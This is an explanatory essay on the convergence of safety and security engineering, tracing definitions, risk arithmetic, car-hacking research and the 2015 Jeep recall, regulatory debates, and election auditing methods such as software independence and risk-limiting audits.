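# How AI safety and AI security became one problem, with the precedents of cars and elections

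## Safety and security as two separate disciplines

Safety engineering deals with harm a system does to people, property or the natural environment. Security engineering deals with deliberate attacks on a system and ways to protect the system, and whatever depends on it, against them. The two fields have their own methods, standards and regulators. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates safety engineering to the 1950s and computer security to the 1960s, when it dealt mostly with communications. Engineers have long known that an attack on a computer can cause an accident, but McDermid judges that the two fields have not integrated their work well.

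Since about 2010, a growing number of engineers have claimed that the division between safety and security no longer fits the machines they build. Their claim, called convergence here, is that the two now share causes, methods and responsible bodies, so nobody can assess one without the other. Hacked cars brought the claim wide attention, and attacks on elections extended it to harm done to public opinion. It now matters a good deal for artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system may malfunction by breaking into someone else's computer. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of what the two disciplines were like when they were separate, and why competent people kept them that way for so long.

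### One lift, two descriptions

A safety engineer starts from the accidents a system could cause. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), which set out a safety vocabulary for computer scientists, defines an accident or mishap as an unplanned event that ends in death, injury, illness, damage to property or harm to the environment. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to an accident. In a passenger lift, one hazard is a landing door that stands open when there is no car behind it. The designer cannot control whether somebody walks through, so the designer tries to keep the door from standing open. Rushby's example is air traffic control, whose designers cannot make pilots alert and therefore try to keep aircraft from coming within, say, two miles of each other horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. *Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and *safety* is protection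 of people and the world from harm that a system causes, whatever the cause of its behaviour.

A common remedy is an interlock, a mechanism that makes one event wait for another. For example, a lift's landing door stays locked until the lift arrives, and the lift doesn't move until the door has closed. Rushby distinguishes safety from reliability. A lift that won't move for a day after every power cut is unreliable but safe. Even if a lift runs exactly as specified for twenty years, it is dangerous if the specification leaves out protection for children's fingers.

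*Security* is the protection of a system, and of what depends on it, against deliberate attack. Suppose the lift serves a floor where a law firm keeps its files. A security engineer starts by asking who might want to get there. A *threat* is a possible deliberate action, or event, that would compromise a system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines the damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the lift, this means that a stranger learns the access codes, alters the controller's settings or puts the lift out of service. A *threat model* describes who might attack, with what means and access, and why. One threat model might describe a visitor with ten minutes and a copied badge, and another a dismissed maintenance engineer who kept the keys. Defences that stop the visitor may not stop the maintenance engineer.

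Safety and security requirements can conflict. When an elevator gets stuck between floors, rescue crews need a release key to open the landing door, but a thief can use the same key to get into the shaft. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, gives remote diagnostic ports and emergency maintenance passwords as the software equivalents. Engineers add them for safety, but attackers can use them to get in.

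### Where the line runs

Engineers have distinguished safety from security in two main ways, by what needs protecting and by whether the harm is intended. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) takes the first approach, describing safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its environment and security in terms of the harm the environment may do to the system. Khlaaf defines them similarly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) takes the second, with safety covering unintentional harm and security covering intentional harm. According to *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), the fundamental question is whether there is an "intelligent and purposefully malicious adversary", someone able to act outside the limits the designers had in mind.

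The two tests usually agree. A worn brake that lets the lift car drop is a safety matter under both, and a thief with a copied badge is a security matter under both. They disagree when a saboteur loosens the brake so that the car falls with a passenger inside. Judged by intent, this is a security matter because the harm was deliberate. Judged by what needs protecting, it is a safety failure because the lift injured the passenger. The tests also disagree about a burst pipe that ruins the lift's controller and hurts nobody. This is a safety matter by intent, because there is no adversary, but a security matter by what needs protecting, because the environment has damaged the system. Khlaaf allows for cases like the pipe by describing the agents and conditions that security guards against as only "often-adversarial".

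Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, use both tests, and their account suggests a way to handle the saboteur, which is to cut the episode in two. The attack on the brake is a security failure, the fall that follows is a safety failure, and security is therefore often a precondition for safety. That seems right, though it concedes that one event can land on two desks. They also admit a grey area in the test of intent, namely people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Children who jump up and down in a lift to see what happens would be a case. (Among AI researchers the dispute over which word covers which problems is still going on.)

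An older proposal, made by Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson in 1992, instead sorts services by the kind of harm they can do. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) reproduces their wording. A service is safety-critical, in a particular setting, if what it does could be enough to inflict "absolute harm" on resources in the care of the organisation that runs it. It is security-critical if it could cause relative harm to those resources but never absolute harm. In Rushby's paraphrase, a safety violation does immediate harm, whereas a security violation creates conditions that allow someone to do harm later. A falling lift is a safety violation. A law firm's leaked list of access codes is a security violation, because it hurts nobody on the day of the leak but leaves the firm more vulnerable to whoever holds the list.

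The word "never" has an odd consequence. It makes the two categories exclusive, so a lift controller that a hacker could use to crush somebody counts as safety-critical and, by the letter of the definition, not as security-critical at all. In 1992 that was a tolerable result. Rushby, writing a year later, could still describe secure systems as those that people trust to keep secrets and safeguard privacy, and few computers of that sort could crush anyone. (Rushby had a different complaint, that the model offered no apparatus for deducing anything and so was not clearly a formal one.)

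### Expected loss and worst case

The disciplines also do different arithmetic. A safety engineer wants to know how often things go wrong and how badly. The chapter *Definitions and Terminology* defines risk as the expected value of harm and credits the definition to Abraham de Moivre, who gave it in a Royal Society paper of 1711. Suppose a design *d* can lead to several harms, where harm *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*(*d*) and severity *s<sub>i</sub>*. The engineer looks for the design that minimises expected loss:

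$$\min_{d}\ \sum_{i} p_i(d)\, s_i$$

A security engineer supposes that somebody is searching for the flaw and will use it. Let *A* be the set of attacks open to the adversary in the threat model, and *L*(*d*, *a*) the loss that attack *a* causes to design *d*. The aim is to make the largest such loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a \in A}\ L(d, a)$$

The second formula has no probabilities. Qi and colleagues explain why with the example of a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times, but that an attacker who controls what leads to it can trigger every time. This failure adds almost nothing to the total in the first formula unless it is enormously severe, but it may determine the entire result of the second.

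The difference is sharper still in software. Hardware components wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but programming faults do not wear. Rushby explains that such a fault produces a failure with certainty whenever a particular combination of inputs and internal state occurs. Engineers can still speak of a failure rate because the inputs arrive more or less at random in ordinary use. An attacker chooses the inputs, so that rate does not apply to attacks, however carefully it was estimated. In response to a draft international guide that applies the safety definition of risk to cyber security, *The Notion of Security Risk* makes the related objection that the notion of probability is out of place there.

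Redundancy is also less reliable against attackers than against accidents. Designers of fault-tolerant systems have several computers do the same calculation and take a majority vote, which works only if the computers fail independently or very nearly so. A member of a mailing list for safety engineers had labelled natural failures and human threats "Murphy vs Satan", after Murphy's law. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, Johnson (2016) replied that attackers can coordinate their attacks on independent components and can attack repeatedly, with a plan for finding weaknesses. Natural failures are unlikely to follow such a pattern.

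However, the contrast comes more from habit than from logic. Safety engineers also reason about worst cases. Bloomfield and Rushby cite civil aviation's requirement that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, and the nuclear industry's "design basis", which sets the worst environmental challenges a plant must withstand. Engineers reason this way partly because they often can't establish how frequently failures will occur. Rushby estimates that testing alone could support a failure rate of one in a billion hours only after roughly a billion hours (just over 114,000 years) without a failure. Certifiers therefore rely heavily on reviews of the design and of how the developers worked.

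Security engineers also need some judgement of likelihood. If *A* contains every conceivable attack, every design may have the same catastrophic worst case, and the formula cannot be used to choose between them. The threat model therefore has to exclude some attacks, and an engineer who leaves out the dismissed maintenance worker has in effect judged that attack improbable. Rushby thought engineers could also measure security in probabilistic terms if they changed what counts as a failure.

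### Separate institutions, often a single word

Civil aviation shows how much engineers can achieve by considering only accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the procedure for a system such as an autopilot. Engineers describe the aircraft, the weather and the sensors, including the ways in which the sensors fail. They state what the autopilot should do and look for circumstances in which this could cause harm, for instance by pitching the nose down without a command. They then set constraints, which may require a failure to be so rare that it is not expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. They check that the constraints cover the hazards and, finally, that the finished system obeys them. Bloomfield and Rushby report no accident of a modern aircraft that came from a failure in this final check. The accidents come from mistakes in earlier steps, as in the fatal crashes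 of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor.

Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, observes that safety engineering traditionally leaves out malevolent behaviour. In aviation, the job of stopping hijackers and other attackers went to other people. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, while the Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, screens passengers.

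Qi and colleagues write that negotiators of international law on nuclear power dealt with safety, which covers accidents, separately from security, which covers malicious actors, and that the rules for sharing information then developed differently. One plausible reason is that a frank report on an accident helps other operators, but one on how an intruder got past the guards also helps the next intruder. By 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency was suggesting that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

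In British regulation, too, the two disciplines work under very different rules and assess risk in very different ways, according to Menon and Vidalis of the University of Hertfordshire. The governing principle in safety is that operators must reduce the risk a system presents to a level "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". A breach can go unnoticed more easily than an accident that injures somebody, so anyone applying the first formula to attacks would probably lack reliable counts.

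Many languages use one word for both safety and security. Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’*, give German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Italian *sicurezza* as examples, and Spiekermann adds Portuguese and Swedish. Dutch, like English, has two words. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, complains that the French *sécurité* confuses even well-informed readers. Zhao makes the fullest case about Chinese, where *anquan* covers both, and proposes keeping that word for safety and using *anbao* for security. In Zhao's example, an attacker gets past the signature check on a car's software update and changes the thresholds of its perception system. A reviewer who reads only of an *anquan* problem may ask for a more thorough analysis of accidents and never ask for a threat model. The example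 is plausible, but Zhao gives no count of real mistakes and grants that Chinese researchers know the difference perfectly well. The lack of a second word also did not stop Chinese standards bodies from issuing separate standards for safety and security, both under the name *anquan*.

### Machines on a network

Safety and security could be handled separately because the computers that held secrets could rarely injure anybody, and an attacker who wanted to misuse a dangerous machine generally had to reach it in person. Rushby describes an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a program that compares measurements from a nuclear reactor with their limits and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations are out of bounds. A naive version starts with every measurement marked as normal, so if it stalls halfway it may miss the dangerous one. A better version starts with every measurement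 marked as out of bounds and clears them one at a time, so if it stalls it errs toward shutting the reactor down. This design works very well against accidents, but it also lets an adversary cause a blackout by interrupting the program. As long as the computer stood alone in a guarded building, preventing such an attack could be left to the guards.

Networked software made it hard to keep safety and security separate. Paul names Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, as one of the attacks that changed safety engineering. *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* (StJohn-Green, 2019) starts from the first reported cyber-attack on a safety instrumented system, the equipment that brings an industrial process to a safe state when something goes wrong. Such an attack can invalidate the argument that the plant is safe, and StJohn-Green thinks networked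 digital technology makes the existing kind of safety analysis inadequate in general.

The same problem arose with medical devices, whose regulator had no tradition of thinking about attackers. Leverett and colleagues recount that in 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered hospitals to stop using the Hospira Symbiq, a drug infusion pump, a year after a security researcher showed that an attacker could reach it over WiFi and change the dose. By then, accidents with infusion pumps, many due to confusing controls, had killed a great many patients, while attackers had killed nobody in a hospital as of 2017. Yet the agency appears never to have recalled a pump because of such accidents.

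## Car hacking from 2010 to 2017, and the claim that safety and security are merging

By 2010 computers controlled almost everything in an ordinary car apart from the steering and the parking brake. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that a luxury model held up to 70 small computers running tens of millions of lines of code. Shared wiring links these computers to support useful features, such as tightening the seat belts when another part of the car predicts a crash, or turning up the radio as the car speeds up. But each computer on a shared line can also send messages to all the others, so somebody who takes over the radio may be able to reach the brakes.

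### From the car's wiring to the telephone network

In 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, connected to the internal network of a complete car and overrode the computers that ran the lights, engine and brakes. They could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that an attacker who can get into a car to connect equipment can also cut the brake lines. The researchers accepted this as a fair objection to their threat model.

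In 2011 the same group, with Stephen Checkoway as first author, dropped the assumption. They supposed that the attacker could obtain a car of the same model and had the skill to study its software, and they varied how close she had to come to the victim's car. She could reach it indirectly, through something such as a mechanic's laptop or a disc that the owner plays, by radio from 5 to 300 metres away, or by telephone from anywhere. At every distance the team found at least one way to take control of the car.

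The longest-range attack route was through a safety feature, the car's built-in cellular phone. The phone was there partly so that the car could call for help after a crash, and it used the voice network for such calls because that network had the widest coverage. The release key for a lift shaft poses the same problem, because it can let in thieves as well as rescue crews, but a thief has to be at the lift, while an attacker could reach the car from a distance.

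Checkoway and colleagues took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both respond to a single command, which for safety only made them chime. They also tracked a car's location, recorded conversations in the cabin, and unlocked and started a car so that an accomplice without technical skill could drive it off. However, they knew of no attacks outside research, and they called the idea of terrorists disabling the brakes of many cars at once highly speculative. They thought theft and eavesdropping were more likely motives.

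The origin of the flaws matters more than the attacks for the claim that safety and security are merging. The researchers found that virtually all the flaws lay where code from one organisation met code from another. A car maker typically writes specifications, buys finished components from suppliers and joins them together, often without seeing the suppliers' source code. Each supplier tests its own part. In the cellular system, for example, the flaw was in the code that connected the supplier's software to the rest of the car, and the researchers found none in the supplier's software. The programmers who wrote the connecting code seem to have misunderstood the assumptions behind that software. This was an ordinary engineering mistake of the sort that also causes accidents, and an attacker could exploit it.

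The researchers told the manufacturer and federal regulators about the flaws privately, and in 2011 they expected the car industry to fix many of them soon. UW CSE (2015), the University of Washington's computer science department, identified the manufacturer as General Motors and said the company had taken five years to issue a fix for millions of vehicles. Softpedia reported that General Motors and the telephone company Verizon had tried in 2011 to block connections between the cars and any server that did not belong to General Motors, but had failed. A software update later fixed the problem. According to a *Wired* article quoted in emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* (2015), the company began sending the update over the cellular network in November 2014 without telling anyone. The university researchers were surprised that the cars could receive updates that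 way.

UW CSE attributed the delay more to the industry's lack of preparation than to negligence. That reading is generous but plausible, since few car makers had any routine for fixing software that nobody had complained about. Koscher at first thought the industry was not ready to respond to publicity, but by 2015 he favoured going public.

### The Jeep and the recall

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, publicly demonstrated a remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee. Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, drove the car along a highway outside St Louis while the two men took it over from a couch miles away (Hackett 2015, *Wired Jeep hack*). They worked through its infotainment system, which combines the radio with an internet connection, and could change the car's speed and control the brakes, transmission, windscreen wipers and radio (Krisher 2016, Associated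 Press). The attack depended on the cellular network of the phone company Sprint, according to a government alert, CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015).

The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, had known of the weakness for a year and a half. Its American company, FCA US, sent a chronology to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US. That document, *RA3/4 Improved Vehicle Security Protection* (2015), dates the discovery to January 2014, when an outside firm tested the radios by trying to break into them. Somebody had accidentally left a communications port open, so the radio accepted commands without identifying the sender. The supplier started work on improvements straight away, but the carmaker did not offer owners an update until 16 July 2015, five days before *Wired* published its account. Sprint closed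 off the long-range route on 22 July, and the carmaker filed a recall report the next day. On 24 July, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles. The forms the company and the regulator filled in were plainly designed for parts that break. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the form that opened the inquiry, lists zero complaints, crashes, injuries and deaths in the agency's own counts. The only other count is a 1 under "Other", for the public demonstration. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) puts the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect at zero.

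The company argued in its report that exploiting the flaw had required expert knowledge, a long time and physical access to a vehicle. This is hard to reconcile with a demonstration conducted from a couch, unless the company meant the access Miller and Valasek needed to develop the attack. Checkoway and colleagues had already distinguished the access needed to develop an attack from the access needed to carry it out. An attacker may need a Jeep to study, but can then attack other Jeeps without touching them.

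### What the recall settled

In the recall, a software flaw that had injured nobody, and that could do harm only if someone broke the law, went through the same procedure as a faulty brake hose. NHTSA's *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), a letter to the company, acknowledged a safety recall under federal law. The next month, the company recalled 7,810 vehicles of another Jeep model over a similar flaw, and NHTSA listed the faulty component under "cybersecurity", a subcategory of software within the electrical system category. Computer-security specialists also recorded the original flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where CERT/CC's entry, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), gives the number of the safety recall.

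The recall did not settle whether a security vulnerability is legally a safety defect. FCA US stated in the recall report that it "has not determined that a Defect exists" within the meaning of the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, and that it was acting to protect its customers. Its letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, stated that the company had decided that a defect relating to motor vehicle safety did exist. The letter was sent under the same Act, which may explain the wording, but the two statements cannot both be right. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* for the end of the inquiry reports that investigators found no confirmed hacking in the records they reviewed and thought the remedies had worked, but closing the case did not amount to a finding that there was no safety defect. Because the company had recalled the vehicles voluntarily, no court had to decide the question.

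NHTSA came closer to a general rule in September 2016. Chemical Facility Security News (2016), a blog, quotes the agency's guidance on automated safety technologies, under which a defect exists in software once the engineering or root cause of a hazard is known. An open port would seem to fit that description even if nobody had exploited it. However, some commenters on the draft had asked for more thought about cybersecurity, and NHTSA left the subject to later guidance while denying that it was giving up its authority. Security standards for cars followed.

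The recall also showed how slowly a repair can spread when owners have to install it themselves or ask a dealer to do it. The company mailed them the new software on a USB drive. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about a quarter of the vehicles still lacked the repair in April 2016, nine months after the recall began. By July 2017 the company had repaired nearly 99 per cent of them. Sprint's block had protected all of the vehicles from long-range attack in the meantime, but a car maker can't always count on a telephone company to do that.

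### Safety after the sale

In 2016, the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, asked Éireann Leverett, Richard Clayton and Ross Anderson how computers in everyday products would affect safety regulation, and what the European Union's rules should look like a decade later. They argued that "safety and security are merging", so safety engineers and security engineers will have to learn each other's fields. Their argument covers topics from the history of car regulation to the staffing of government agencies.

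For decades car makers held that an injured person should sue the driver. The US Congress created the safety regulator NHTSA in 1966, after a campaign by Ralph Nader, and the agency at first believed that crash tests would be enough to make cars safe. Leverett, Clayton and Anderson describe in the fuller version of the study, *Standardisation and Certification of Safety, Security and Privacy* (2017), how the regulator learned that manufacturers also needed a financial incentive, which the threat of expensive recalls provided. Certification before sale had therefore proved insufficient even before anybody worried about hackers.

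Networked software weakens certification further. A car that passes its tests may become dangerous five years later, even if nothing in it has changed, because somebody has found a flaw and published a tool for exploiting it. The manufacturer can change the software, but then the car on the road is no longer exactly the one the laboratory tested. Leverett and colleagues therefore expected safety regulation to move from inspection before sale to something like the monthly updates of a computer or phone, which they thought would be "a severe shock to the regulatory system".

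Another difficulty is that cars last for decades, while phones go out of support after a few years. In 2017, even Google stopped issuing patches for its Nexus phones after three years. Leverett and colleagues asked who would write patches in 2030, 2040 and 2050 for software in a car sold in 2020, and gave the example of a 25-year-old Land Rover that had spent ten years in the British countryside before its export to Kenya. Scrapping cars early would be a poor solution, since by their estimate building a car takes about as much energy as the fuel it burns in its lifetime.

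If manufacturers published their software after ten years for others to maintain, testing changes would be expensive. Engineers test changes in a "lab car", a rig that contains all of a vehicle's computers along with equipment to simulate driving. Each rig costs at least $50,000, and manufacturers want to rebuild the rigs for newer models. Car makers can't maintain some components at all, because the suppliers will neither promise long-term support nor hand over the source code. Checkoway and colleagues had blamed this arrangement for the original flaws. Leverett and colleagues suspected that regulators would have to compel manufacturers to remain able to issue patches for decades.

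Remote updates also change what a regulator can reasonably demand. A conventional recall of a very large number of cars may cost billions of dollars, so a regulator orders one only for a serious hazard. If the same repair costs a few million to develop, test and send out, the regulator should also require repairs for hazards that do only millions in damage. This argument applies equally to accidental faults and attacks. Both need the same system for sending out repairs, which is probably the best practical reason for handling them together. General Motors already had such a system by 2015, while Fiat Chrysler was mailing USB drives. But a channel through which a manufacturer can change the software of a million cars is also an attractive target, and an attacker who gets past the check on an update can create the kind of hazard that updates are meant to remove.

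Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer already could not escape liability for an injury by blaming a hacker who had tampered with the product, if the design allowed a foreseeable attack. Leverett and colleagues thought it clearly negligent to sell a networked device that nobody could patch. But the directive did not cover services. If faulty navigation caused an accident, the maker of a device such as a Garmin navigator would be liable, but the provider of an online service such as Google Maps would not, although both do the same job. Leverett and colleagues feared that manufacturers would move dangerous functions onto remote servers to avoid liability, and they recommended extending the directive to services.

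### Who should employ the experts

Leverett and colleagues wanted the regulators of cars, medical devices and electricity to acquire security expertise and work under general laws on matters such as liability and the disclosure of flaws. They preferred this to a single powerful cybersecurity regulator because the safety of a product depends on how people use it. Road safety, for example, involves drivers and roads as well as vehicles, and at least 26 European agencies already dealt with it. They expected security in many sectors to be mostly about safety, and secondarily about privacy.

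Security rules can backfire when the people writing them don't understand the industry, as happened with the American electricity grid. The grid's reliability regulator required extra security controls at any power station able to start up while the rest of the grid was down, but didn't let operators pass the cost on to customers. Fossil-fuel stations generally need auxiliary diesel generators to start this way, so managers were removing the generators to avoid the rule. This left the grid less able to recover from an attack or an ordinary breakdown.

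The obstacle was a shortage of people with security expertise. Leverett and colleagues wrote that until a few years before 2017, no car company executive knew that their firm needed a cryptographer. A large maker of power equipment might have three or four security specialists among 10,000 engineers. Regulators were worse off. The typical European regulator of medical devices employed no engineers, and an agency with the money to hire one would sensibly choose a safety engineer first. Leverett and colleagues therefore proposed a new European Safety and Security Engineering Agency, preferably in Brussels, which would lend expertise to all the sector regulators and collect data on accidents, breaches and flaws. By then, first-year students at Cambridge, Anderson's university, were learning safety and security in one course, as two parts of limiting harm.

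### Counting the injured

Attacks on cars did not appear in the accident statistics in this period, although one might expect them to if safety and security were merging. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no attacks outside research in 2011. FCA US reported none on its radios in July 2015, and NHTSA's investigators later confirmed none in the records they reviewed. Road accidents killed more than 25,000 people a year in the European Union and caused about fifty times as many minor injuries. Most of those accidents had nothing to do with defective cars, so the death toll does not measure the harm from ordinary faults, but it does give a sense of scale. No deaths from attacks were known, and it would have taken about 250 a year to raise the toll by one per cent.

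Ordinary defects, by contrast, had long been killing people. Leverett and colleagues recall the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision and cause a fatal fire. Ford had argued to the regulator that a recall would cost more than the burns and deaths. Public anger led to the case being reopened, and in 1977 Ford recalled 1.5 million cars. On the evidence up to 2017, a regulator trying to save the most lives with a fixed budget would have spent very little on preventing car hacking.

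Investigators could miss an attack, however, because a crash caused by tampered software might look like driver error or a random fault. Leverett and colleagues also doubted whether a manufacturer's own engineer, called in to help the police, would be entirely frank about a new kind of hack. And thieves were certainly attacking cars electronically. Leverett and colleagues mention tools that exploit remote keys, and in about 2013 Volkswagen sued two universities to delay the publication of a flaw in its key system that thieves were already using. These attackers wanted money, as Checkoway and colleagues had expected.

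The other reason is that attacks can happen all at once. Ordinary brake failures are scattered across years and places, whereas one command might reach every car with the same flaw. If an attacker disabled the brakes of one in a hundred of the 1.4 million recalled vehicles, 14,000 vehicles would lose their brakes on the same day. Nobody could estimate the risk of such an attack from past injuries, and the only relevant experiment made two cars chime. The case for the recall therefore rested on worst-case reasoning, which a safety regulator borrowed from security engineering and applied to a hazard for which it had counted no injuries. The decision was sensible because the repair was cheap, but it would be much harder to justify if each repair cost as much as a new engine.

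Infusion pumps show that a worst-case attack can get attention that ordinary deaths do not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted against the hackable Hospira pump but not, as far as Leverett and colleagues could tell, against pumps with confusing controls. On some versions of one pump, a nurse raises the dose with the 2 key and lowers it with the 0 key. On other versions with the same model number, the keys are 5 and 0. A typical hospital may use pumps from six manufacturers. Leverett and colleagues cite research estimating that usability faults in medical devices kill about as many people as die on the roads.

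These faults are not hard to prevent in principle. Aviation regulators require pilots to retrain before flying a very different type of aircraft. Airlines have to pay for the retraining, so Boeing gave its 757 and 767 the same cockpit. Hospitals face no such rule. The FDA approved devices by reviewing documents, which did not have to include any study of how people used the device. Deaths also came one at a time, mostly among patients who were already very ill, so few people noticed a pattern.

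Leverett and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that attacks are harder to ignore. The comparison supports their view that a safety regulator will act on a security flaw, but it is also a reason for caution about merging safety and security, because a regulator with a small staff may spend its time on a dramatic flaw that has hurt nobody and neglect a dull one. The FDA's action also did little for security. Researchers had found similar problems in at least 300 other devices, and Leverett and colleagues say the agency was unwilling to investigate how many more were vulnerable. Manufacturers said that hospitals should block attacks at the edge of their networks, while hospitals said that manufacturers should build devices nobody could hack.

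### National security and safety policy

Government security expertise is mostly in intelligence agencies, and Leverett and colleagues warned that these agencies could come to override safety policy. Their main example is the smart electricity meter. In 2009 the British government decided to install these meters, aiming for 80 per cent of homes by 2020. The following year Anderson, Leverett and a colleague asked whether it was wise to give every home a remote off switch without making sure that an enemy could not use it. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, then helped to redesign the meters' security.

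GCHQ concentrated on the risk that a hostile state might shut down the grid at a time of tension, a serious hazard that the authors had raised themselves. Its officials paid little attention to customers who might tamper with meters to steal electricity, or to power companies that might use meters to cheat customers, although the energy regulator was concerned that fraud against customers could get worse. The agency chose the threats that mattered to it, but this example does not show that anyone was physically harmed as a result.

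Safety regulators and intelligence agencies conflict more directly over how to handle flaws. A safety regulator wants manufacturers to learn of a flaw and fix it, and the public to be told after a reasonable delay. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against its own targets. The EU's directive on network and information security made operators of critical infrastructure report flaws and breaches to a central national body. Leverett and colleagues worried that these reports would usually go to an intelligence agency. The EU's own cybersecurity agency had no duty to tell the affected regulators or consumers what it learned. The new agency they proposed was meant partly as a counterweight to the intelligence agencies.

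An example came in May 2017, while they were finishing the paper. A malicious program called WannaCry spread around the world using an attack tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency and exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Several British hospitals stopped admitting accident and emergency patients. A review group set up by President Obama had earlier recommended that the agency disclose the great majority of the flaws it found, but Obama had equivocated.

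## Election security from voting machines to propaganda, up to 2019

Unlike a brake failure in a car, a computer's miscount of an election may go unnoticed, because the ballot is secret and voters cannot look up their own votes in the total. By the time Russia attacked the 2016 US election, specialists in voting systems had worked on this problem for about ten years and had found a check that catches programming mistakes and fraud equally well. Vote counting is therefore perhaps this period's clearest success in treating safety and security as one problem. But no known attack in 2016 altered the count, and one of the operations consisted largely of people posting opinions on the internet. It is much less clear that security engineering can counter that kind of operation.

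### Checking the result instead of the machine

In the early 2000s many American counties bought touch-screen voting machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. If somebody questioned a result, officials could do little except have the same machine report its stored votes again. Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Wack, who worked at the federal institute that was helping to draft guidelines for voting machines, proposed a requirement that such machines could not meet in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006). They called a voting system *software-independent* if an unnoticed change or error in its software cannot alter an election's outcome without leaving a way to detect the alteration.

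Software independence sets the same requirement for a "change" made by an attacker and an "error" made by a programmer. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, explains the requirement with an imaginary adversary who can secretly replace any of the software. If she could then rig an election without fear of detection, the system fails the requirement. Rivest adds that the adversary also represents the limits of ordinary testing, since two transposed characters in a large program may change a result without anyone noticing. Worst-case reasoning usually takes a lot of work because designers have to defend against so much. It takes less here because they need some other way to find out who won, and don't have to prove anything about the software.

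Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". The most familiar example is the optical scanner. A voter marks a paper ballot, a scanner counts it, and the paper goes into a box so that people can recount it by hand. Paper also lets officials correct a wrong result without rerunning the election, which Rivest calls *strong* software independence.

Rivest considers some ways to check voting machines without paper or cryptography and finds them inadequate. Officials can cast known votes on a few machines during the election and check the totals, which would expose many bugs. However, malicious code could count correctly on those machines if a voter working with the attacker could signal which machines were in real use. Officials could also run systems from different manufacturers side by side and compare them, but Rivest thinks this would be difficult at best to arrange.

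He also applies the test to the electronic poll books that staff use to check voters in. If a poll book leaves no paper record, nobody can verify afterwards whether the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. A polling station with software-independent scanners can therefore still depend on software for its count of voters.

### How many ballots to count

Counting every ballot by hand would establish who won, but it is slow and usually unnecessary. In 2007 the statistician Philip Stark introduced the *risk-limiting audit*, in which officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. The limit applies whatever caused the error, and they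 list equipment failures, voters' mistakes and deliberate fraud among the possible causes. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the audit has at least a 95 per cent chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

The simplest version is a ballot-polling audit, which needs nothing from the machines except the reported result. Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 55 per cent to 45. The margin *m* is 0.10, and officials choose a risk limit α of 0.05. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1 + *m*, or 1.1, for each ballot they draw for Alice, and by 1 − *m*, or 0.9, for each one for Bob. They confirm Alice's victory when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20. If the election was really a tie, the multipliers average 1, and the score has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The chance is smaller if Bob really won.

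If the report is correct, the score tends to rise. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, and the average amount that one ballot adds is

$$\frac{1+m}{2}\ln(1+m)+\frac{1-m}{2}\ln(1-m)\;\approx\;\frac{m^2}{2}$$

The logarithm of the score has to reach ln(1/α), so the expected number of ballots *n* is roughly

$$n\;\approx\;\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2/2}\;=\;\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}\;=\;\frac{2\ln 20}{0.1^2}\;\approx\;599$$

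*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula and rounds the answer to 600. For a five-point margin it gives 2,400, four times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. The formula agrees quite well with simulations. For a 60–40 result and a 10 per cent risk limit, *ClipAudit* (2017) reports an estimate of 115 ballots from the formula and an average of 119 from simulations.

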